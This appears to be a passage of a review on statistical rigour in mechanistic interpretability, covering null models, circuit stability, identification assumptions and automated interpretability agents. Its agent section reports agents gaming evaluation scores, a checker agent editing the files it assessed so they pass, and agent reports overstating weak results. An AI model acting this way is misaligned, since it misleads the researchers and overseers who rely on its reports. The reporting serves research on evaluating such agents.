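3. Repeat the analysis with different prompts, random seeds and settings to see how much the result varies.
4. Correct for the number of components or explanations tested.
5. Report the uncertainty, the error that remains, and any other explanations that fit equally well.

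More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if every allowed explanation fits badly, if several fit equally well, or if the researcher has measured something other than what the claim is about. A researcher could also choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The framework doesn't prevent this, but it requires researchers to declare the choice. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

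### Choosing a null model

Suppose a researcher runs the same analysis on a trained network and on B random ones. *Dead Salmons* calculates a p-value as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

*Dead Salmons* compares probes of BERT, an early language model from Google, with probes of 100 copies that have random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes of the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain this information, but much of it can also be decoded from the random copies, because it is already in the tokens and survives a pass through random layers. Measuring what the trained layers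 add therefore requires a comparison with random networks, since beating guessing shows only that the information can be decoded.

The choice of null model therefore determines what a test can show. In another test, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they add to the location information in the token vectors. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained version of the model. Many of these controls need no retraining.

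Scores based on interventions need controls too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. An SAE can therefore be useful for editing a model even if training has not found the model's own features.

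Beating a null model is not enough to establish a causal claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labels SAE features in Pythia models by the next token most strongly associated with their activity. It accepts a label if that token is more than four times as common as usual when the feature is active. All 16 null features, such as random directions, failed this test. The paper then ablates strongly associated features and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting the labelled token in particular. This happened for 45% of the 405 features compared, against 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels clearly carry causal information, but more than half failed this direct test, and some of those features may have effects too small for it to detect.

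### Testing many components at once

If a researcher uses a 5% significance level to test 10,000 features that have no effect, about 500 will pass by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false positive but can miss weak effects that are real.

The correction also means that random-network tests need more networks. For 100 components, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, and a p-value that low requires at least 1,999 random networks. One can instead compare the best score among the 100 components with the best score in each random network, which can work with about 20 networks.

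Researchers who can tolerate some mistakes may instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. A knockoff has the same statistical relationships with the other features as the original does, but no connection of its own to the label. A feature counts as a discovery if its measured relationship to the label is stronger than its knockoff's by a wide enough margin. The method selected 129 features at a target rate of 10%. It controls errors about which features are related to the labels, and showing that the model uses a feature would still take an intervention.

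### How much do circuits vary?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuit discovery is. They first computed the exact patching effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

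An average over many prompts can be reliable even when the effect varies between prompts. If an effect has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 0.05. But a circuit search keeps or discards each connection by comparing its average effect with a cut-off, so a small error can change the result for any connection near the cut-off.

They then repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using a refined gradient method (EAP-IG). The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), choosing a later year, and subject-verb agreement. They varied the prompts in three ways. A bootstrap sample draws from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and about 37% are missing. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in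 either.

| How the prompts varied | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means two 100-connection circuits share about 72 connections. The low disagreement for paraphrases is misleading because that comparison left out the verb task, on which the Llama circuits did very badly. On the other tasks, paraphrases and new prompts gave similar results.

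Changing the settings had larger effects. In one version of Llama, two variants of the gradient method found IOI circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one connection. Both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so they are better evidence that the search failed than that the model has two good circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits found by 330 searches with different settings for the later-year task contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections between them, and seven of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

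Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passes, with an overlap of 1.00. They studied one family of search methods. They point out that instability is consistent with there being several correct circuits but doesn't prove it. Some of the instability may disappear with more data or better estimates.

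Overlap also treats all connections as equally important. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia would fail the 0.8 standard, even though the circuits did almost the same thing. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They also report how small a difference their test could detect, as researchers should whenever they claim to find no difference. Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a specialised advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

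### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers often check results while an experiment is running, stop when the results look convincing, or concentrate on cases where an explanation seems weak. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, those in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) account for these practices.

The method applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a network and a proposed algorithm agree after an intervention. The researcher first specifies a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. The method then certifies a claim about the average score over both, such as "the average is at least 0.90", at a chosen confidence level.

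If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a simple 95% interval extends √(ln(40)/(2n)) on either side of the observed average, or 0.043 for 1,000 tests. But each extra look at the results gives the interval another chance to be wrong. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every n at once. One version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, giving each later one a smaller share. The researcher can then stop at any time, but after 1,000 tests the interval extends 0.095 on either side, more than twice as far.

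A second version is usually narrower. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. If m is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The method rules out m if the gambler reaches $20. When the scores vary little, the gambler's money grows quickly if m is wrong, which reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

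Researchers can test likely failures more often and then reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose that 10% of the declared interventions are of a suspicious kind, but they make up 37% of the tests. Each suspicious test then gets a weight of 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, and each other test gets 0.90/0.63, or about 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the declared quantity, provided the researcher chooses how to sample each test before seeing its score. Some of the tests always come from the declared distribution, which prevents any weight from becoming very large.

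Asiaee tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions of it. The best version that kept half the units in one hidden layer agreed with the original 99% of the time when the interventions had a 10% chance of swapping each remaining unit. Certifying agreement of at least 90% took 64 tests. When the chance of swapping was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Readers can therefore learn little from a certificate unless they know which interventions it covers.

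For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96–97% of the original behaviour on average. Certifying at least 90% recovery took 102 tests for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the 3-head circuit. Both certificates can be correct, so we can't use them to decide which circuit is the better explanation. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%, which hides circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does.

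The method's guarantees held up in simulations, including when the researcher checked the results after every 10 tests. Focusing on likely failures was less successful. In one case, it raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131. To show that a poor explanation was poor, the best adaptive method took a median of 118 tests, against 88 for ordinary sampling. As Asiaee acknowledges, the method addresses estimation but not identification, so it can show that a score is reliably high without showing that the explanation is right.

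### Validation and identification

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers often confuse validation with identification. Validation shows that an intervention had the expected effect. Identification requires reasons to think the effect singles out the proposed mechanism. For example, patching the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 had the expected effect, but seems to have worked mostly through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

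Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind claims based on activation patching:

- **Circuit completeness:** the patched components account for all the causal pathways behind the behaviour.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

A researcher needs to meet more of these criteria for some claims than for others. For example, completeness is needed to claim that a set of components is the circuit for a task, but not to claim that one head contributes to the answer.

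One coder checked whether 10 papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probes stated their identification assumptions in the main text. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and three did so in part. The other two clearly separated validation from identification, and both were mainly about the failings of existing methods.

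Two coders then assessed 30 papers from their titles, abstracts, venues and other metadata, and again found no such section. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect:

| What the coders judged | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether the paper tests what would falsify its claim | 77% | 0.52 |
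| Use of validation in place of identification | 77% | 0.43 |

Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used validation in place of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. The larger audit has a more basic weakness, because an abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The evidence for missing sections therefore comes mainly from the 10 papers, and a paper can discuss its assumptions without a separate section. Wang and colleagues, for instance, defined completeness for the IOI circuit, tested it and reported large gaps.

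Lin and Liu's proposed remedy doesn't depend on these counts. They want papers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy identifies it. The main text should list each assumption with the evidence for it, test it or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these statements could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could turn out to be false.

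### Does a method that works need a guarantee?

A practical researcher might object that none of this matters if a method works. Joshi and colleagues give examples of methods that work: concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, steering can make a model refuse, and probes can predict whether a statement is true. They also discuss Nanda and colleagues' (2025) proposal to judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks.

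Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success may be enough for exploration, but argue that success on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee success on others. For example, edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. Success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if the task rules out explanations that would pass it but fail in the situation that matters. An identification result gives the conditions under which a method recovers the right variable, so developers know which assumptions to check before they rely on the method.

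This reply is strongest when developers can't test the situations they are worried about. When they can, testing the method in those situations may be easier and more convincing than a theorem whose assumptions might not hold. Practical tests still need statistical standards. *Dead Salmons* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty.

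## What people decide and what AI agents can take over

Statistical checks apply to an analysis that has already been designed. Before intervening on a network, someone has to choose a behaviour to study, a set of inputs and a measure of success. The network's response doesn't show whether those choices were sensible. AI agents now make some of them too.

### Seven decisions in one analysis

The original study of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small shows how much depends on such choices:

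| Decision | What the original researchers chose | What another choice would change |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Preferring the right name to the repeated one | Explaining why the model predicts a name at all, and not "him", would probably involve other components |
| Prompts to contrast | A version with three unrelated names | Swapping the two names leaves a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition seem to do little |
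| Metric | Logit difference | An automated search that preserved this metric missed the heads that lower the right name's score |
| Units | Whole attention heads | A search over directions found a variable that many heads carry together |
| Threshold | Keep heads that contribute as little as 1% | A stricter cut-off would give a smaller circuit |
| Algorithm | Discard the repeated name and output the other | Counting names also solves the task, and one circuit extracted from the model seems to work that way |
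| Names | "Name mover", "S-inhibition head" | The names describe what the heads do on these prompts and may not fit elsewhere |

Nobody can be wrong about which behaviour to study, although some behaviours are more worth explaining than others. But a metric can be a poor match for the question, and a proposed algorithm can be false. When two analysts disagree, at least one may have made a mistake, or they may have answered different questions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

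### How often defensible choices change the conclusion

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement on the IOI task. The study varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

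A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement gave the part of the model that mattered most (early, middle or late layers) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two analyses picked at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in early layers. The next most common, produced by 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in late layers.

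Standardising one choice helped less than one might hope:

| What all the analyses had in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The ablation method | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
| The number of connections in the circuit | 27.5% |

The last row is the most informative. Circuit size was a result of the analysis, not one of the seven choices. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections received the same statement. Based on Mahale's counts for each size, circuits of equal size with up to 2,000 connections received different statements about 45% of the time.

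Makou and colleagues had found that different-looking circuits could do the same computation, so Mahale checked whether these circuits did. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections, partly because the circuits differ in size. A 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one has an overlap of just 0.1%. Mahale also compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, meaning that the agreement was almost exactly what chance would give for circuits of that accuracy. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

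That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has many rival mechanisms for the task. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between two names, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. The largest were right on 95%, which leaves few errors to compare. A careful analyst would probably reject a circuit that can't do the task, so competent analysts might disagree less often than 73% of the time. Across all pairs of equal-sized circuits, the circuits produced different statements less often than random ones did (27.5% against 42.3%), but those with 500 to 2,000 connections did so more often than random ones.

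### Explanations filed with regulators

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". Circuits are one possible source of such documentation. Mahale proposes that a provider should first list the defensible ways of doing the analysis and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider could then file only a statement that accounts for a set share of the results, such as 80%, 90% or 95%. The IOI statement reached 41%. The simplest statement for an affected person had only two possible versions and still reached just 73%.

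This rule is practical because a regulator could apply it without deciding which analysis is correct. But a provider could easily satisfy it by listing only methods that agree, or by filing a statement so vague that every analysis supports it. Even a statement that all the methods support may be false, since they may share a flaw. The evidence so far comes from one small model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned a replication on another model but had not run it.

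*CIRCUS* (2026) uses the same variation to separate a stable core of connections from those that depend on the analyst's choices. It runs a circuit search under many settings and sorts connections by how often they recur. The paper acknowledges that this frequency depends on which settings the analyst includes.

### What an analyst is able to discover

Analysts can also disagree because they have different tools. Joshi and colleagues argue that what someone can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Someone who can only look at, weigh and lift the filings will find no difference between them, but someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

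In Yavuz's neural network experiments on capital cities, for example, an analyst who could only zero the 12 neurons, and not swap their values between questions, could not have told that they carried little information about the answer.

Some findings are still facts about the network, just as a filing can be magnetised before anyone brings a magnet near it. But some patches activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, in the way that a strong magnet can magnetise plain iron.

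### Human concepts and new words

People choose which concepts to look for in a model, and they tend to choose concepts they already have. Joshi and colleagues warn that people can therefore project human ideas onto the model's unfamiliar structure. They compare this to topic modelling, a way of grouping documents by their vocabulary, where a label can make an arbitrary group seem meaningful.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. If a model uses a concept that people lack, an analyst may miss it or mislabel it with the nearest familiar word. The paper proposes inventing new words for such concepts. People could combine these words with ordinary language to discuss and control a model. The paper acknowledges that some new words would come up too rarely to catch on.

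Researchers already coin terms for parts of neural networks on a small scale. "S-inhibition head", for example, has no everyday meaning, and they defined it by the heads' effect on other heads. Chess concepts taken from a machine have improved grandmasters' play, which suggests that people can learn ideas from machines. But people can use a new term, just like an old one, without understanding what it refers to, so each new term needs a test for when it applies.

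### Labelling by people and by machines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce hundreds of thousands of features per layer, too many for people to label. Automated tools instead give a language model text that activates a feature and prompt it to write a label. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels from one such tool, Delphi, and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, two were false, and three were hard to read.

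They then compared Delphi with an AI agent and human experts on 27 features. The main tests measure how well a language model can use a description of a feature to predict which sentences or words activate it. Delphi averaged 83.8%, the agent 81.6% and the experts 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations were better and that the scoring penalised the experts for being careful. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on the sentence test. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Weak activations make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones, so a label that covers them is harder to apply.

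Some of the experts' labels may also have been less accurate, since the people who preferred them had also set the criteria. Either way, the agent learned to pursue the score. On one feature it reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of about 2%, without investigating further. It also seldom used steering, the tool that could show how a feature affects the output, because the scores didn't reward it.

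Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead trained models to describe their own features and the effects of intervening on their activations. A model trained to explain itself generally did so better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. The training answers came from existing interpretability methods, so the models may also have learned those methods' mistakes.

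### How an interpretability agent works

A one-shot label involves no experiment. An agent can run its own, and *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about this work, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that takes a known circuit and explains it one component at a time:

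1. **Observe.** The agent writes and runs code to record the component's activations or attention on sample inputs.
2. **Propose.** It writes a short hypothesis about what the component does.
3. **Design.** It plans an intervention and states which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it.
4. **Test.** It writes the code and runs it, with up to five attempts.
5. **Revise.** If the result refutes the hypothesis, it returns to step 2 with the failed idea on record. After three hypotheses it moves on, keeping the last one as tentative.

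One small model calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". An agent proposed that the model's first MLP detects whether a character is "x". It planned to swap the MLP's activations between "x" and other characters, which should change the output as if the characters had changed. That plan tests the whole hypothesis. In a case with a weaker plan, an agent proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier words to detect spam, but the planned test did not check the claim about earlier words.

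Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. These transformers implement known programs, so the right answers are known. The table also includes a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role, out of five roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
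| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks correctly identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2), on a sample | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B components correctly explained | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Not tested |

The scores in the first row slightly overstate the agents' ability, since always choosing the most common role would score 44%. For the three stronger models, hypotheses almost always followed from the observations, and the problems arose later, in planning and running tests. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often failed to run them, while Claude ran its code reliably but planned weaker tests. Newer models may well make fewer coding errors.

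Gemini's results are the most worrying because it identified the most tasks on the benchmark but gave wrong explanations for seven of the ten components in Llama-3-8B. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that a good score on artificial models is weak evidence of good performance on real ones.

A correct answer doesn't show that an agent ran a proper experiment either. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model in the other 4. Explanations based only on behaviour can still be useful for prediction, as Barez and colleagues point out, but they are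 not evidence about what a component does.

### Finding features as well as explaining them

HyVE starts with a circuit that someone has already found. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which also searches for features. When asked about Spanish, for example, it looks for features that are more active on Spanish prompts than on others. To test a feature's label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the label on seven measures and revises it.

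The first label for one feature in Google's Gemma-2 models was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. It missed that the feature responded to informal French, which the revised labels included. For another feature, the agent reported that two readings fitted about equally well, which is more honest than choosing one.

The overall results are less convincing. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. With Claude, the original ranked first for 16.7% of features and each revision for between 16.7% and 23.3%, close to an even split. Comparing only the first label with the final one would be a better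 test. The seven measures also leave out steering, so a high-ranking label may still describe a feature that has no effect on the output.

### Why published explanations are a flawed answer key

Nobody has a list of right answers for ordinary language models, so an obvious test is whether an agent can reproduce what human researchers published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 this way, using six circuits from earlier papers. The tasks included IOI, completing acronyms and tracking which object is in which box. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent's explanations came fairly close, but so did those from a version of Claude that received one fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments.

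Some mismatches may not have been the agent's fault. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still fit the prompts the earlier researchers used, but an agent that tested more widely would be marked down for finding that it doesn't always hold.

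Some matches may reflect what the agent remembered rather than what it worked out. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. Its explanations mostly avoided the original terms and contained mistakes, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that it might be recalling the circuit.

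To test whether Claude was using the evidence at all, its experimental results were mixed with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it had already memorised the answer.

One proposed test doesn't need a known correct answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The test therefore scores each group of heads from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable its members are with each other than with heads outside the group. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. Even when the test shows that heads belong together, it can't show that "name mover" is the right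 description of what they do.

### Do explanations help people?

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared people's performance with and without an explanation. They had trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy and generated hypotheses about how its behaviour changed during training. Some hypotheses came from groups of SAE features, and others from a language model that summarised the games.

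Three developers of the game environment rated the hypotheses without knowing their source. They found 90% of the language model's hypotheses helpful, a higher share than for any other source. In a second study, 32 people saw pairs of short excerpts and judged which came from later in training. Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses tested improved their accuracy, but only 1 of the 6 from the language model did. The best hypothesis raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and one lowered it by 28.

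The study collected 277 responses across 18 hypotheses, so the figure for each hypothesis is rough. The short excerpts also disadvantaged the language model's hypotheses, which tended to describe patterns across a whole game. The SAE belonged to a separate model that read the transcripts, so the study tested explanations of behaviour rather than of causal components. Even with these limits, experts' approval of an explanation was a poor predictor of whether it would help anyone.

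Researchers can run a similar comparison with AI agents in place of people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures an interpretability tool by how much better an agent's predictions are with it than without it. A good tool does not always help an agent. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests agents on models with deliberately hidden behaviours, agents did not use one of the tools in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Noisy tools also distracted them from strategies that would have worked.

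### What to delegate and how to check it

Agents can also check research, including the work of other agents. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that reads a study, reruns its code and tests whether its findings hold on new data or models. Across 20 studies by AI agents and 10 by people, it found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and 51 that they had missed. In one report, an AI agent wrote that its results strongly supported the known IOI circuit, even though the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, an agent claimed that a circuit was important, even though ablating it did less damage than ablating random components.

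Someone who read only the first report might have believed it, particularly since the conclusion was already famous. When the checking agent could not run code, its agreement with human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. People were still better at interpretation. In one study, they noticed that a number presented as an average over several tasks came from only one task.

People need to monitor the checker too. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to assess to make them pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that automating the research requires automating its evaluation, and that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating the evaluators.

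These results support delegating work to agents when someone can verify the outcome by running it again. That includes writing code for interventions, generating rival hypotheses, testing thousands of components and repeating an analysis under different settings. An agent could routinely run a grid like Mahale's, so analysts wouldn't have to pick one setting and hope the choice didn't affect the result.

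Before people accept an agent's explanation, they should be able to see the prediction it made before each test, its code, its failed attempts and the results of the same test on random components. If the circuit is well known, the agent should also be tested on one it can't have read about. A different agent can do much of this checking, but it should not be able to change the evidence.

People still have to decide which behaviour to explain and how much error to tolerate, because both depend on what the explanation is for. An engineer fixing one wrong answer can accept an explanation that covers a few prompts, but a regulator deciding whether a system treats loan applicants fairly needs one that covers more cases. An agent that optimises a score can't determine which purpose the explanation serves unless somebody specifies it.

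## Predicting behaviour in new situations

Researchers explain a network using a limited set of prompts, but people then use the network on prompts that nobody has tried. To be a useful guide, an account such as the two-variable algorithm for Alpaca's price-range task should do the following:

- **Predict outputs on new inputs.** The account should still predict the model's answer when the question contains typos.
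- **Predict the effects of changes.** Swapping the "above the lower bound" variable should change the answer as expected on new prompts too.
- **Explain failures.** When the model gets an answer wrong, researchers should be able to find the comparison that went wrong.

### When a causal finding carries over

Transportability is the part of causal inference that deals with when an effect measured in one setting will hold in another. Suppose that ablating a component lowers a model's refusal rate by 50 percentage points on short prompts and by 10 points on long ones. If 80% of the test prompts are short, the average drop is 42 points. If only 20% of users' prompts are short, the average drop for users is 18 points. In general, if z stands for the kind of prompt,

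effect in the new setting = Σ_z (effect on prompts of kind z) × (share of kind z in the new setting)

This formula works only if the effect on each kind of prompt is the same in both settings and researchers have measured that effect for every kind of prompt that occurs in the new setting.

A network's structural equations carry over exactly to new prompts because its weights don't change, whereas a drug may work differently in a new population because people's bodies differ. A simplified explanation of the network may still fail, because a new kind of prompt may activate components that were inactive in the original experiments. Reweighting the original results can't reveal the effects of these components, because nobody measured them.

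Joshi and colleagues argue that knowledge edits fail on new prompts because of unexamined assumptions about transportability. They leave open whether transportability theory can predict, before an edit is made, which prompts it will work on.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, would answer correctly on five tasks. For each task, they chose two changes to the prompts that lowered the model's accuracy without altering the underlying task.

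| Task | Changes to the prompts | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Price range | New currency format; typos | 96% → 91%; 96% → 80% |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Names from another language; reworded sentences | 98% → 83%; 98% → 71% |
| Recalling facts (RAVEL) | Another language; different worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 86%; 90% → 78% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Different symbols for the options; distracting text | 65% → 60%; 65% → 55% |
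| Following an instruction to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter (UnlearnHP) | Increased length; reworded template | 97% → 96%; 97% → 92% |

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the key variable of a known algorithm:

1. Use distributed alignment search to find the subspace V that carries the variable.
2. Collect some verified inputs, which are familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
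3. Run the model on the new input and save its value of V.
4. Copy that value into runs on several verified inputs. Leave the rest of the activations at that location, called B for background, as they were.
5. Measure how reliably the outputs change to the answer that the algorithm predicts from the copied value.

Suppose the new prompt asks which country Paris is in, and the model answers "France". Copying V into a run about Tokyo should change that run's answer from "Japan" to "France". If copying V also produces "France" in runs on many other prompts, V carries the answer in the usual way. If it often fails to, the model may have reached its answer in another way, and the method rates the answer as less likely to be right. The method doesn't require the correct answer, because it compares the patched outputs with the model's original answer.

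Formally, the method estimates

P(Y | V) = Σ_B P(Y | V, B) P(B | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

The probability of the answer given the key variable is the average of its probability over many backgrounds. If the answer's probabilities with three backgrounds are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.7. The average can use randomly chosen verified inputs because V and B come from different prompts and are therefore independent.

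Value probing, a method that takes less compute, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the possible values of V, such as "the right name comes first" and "the right name comes second". It then scores a new input without patching its activations. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value, so a representation that falls between two values gets a low score.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that need no causal analysis. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. The other trains a probe on the model's activations, for example at the last token of the prompt, to separate right answers from wrong ones.

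They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows one changed setting for each task, with the best of four versions of the confidence score.

| Setting | Confidence | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
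| IOI, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, increased length | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

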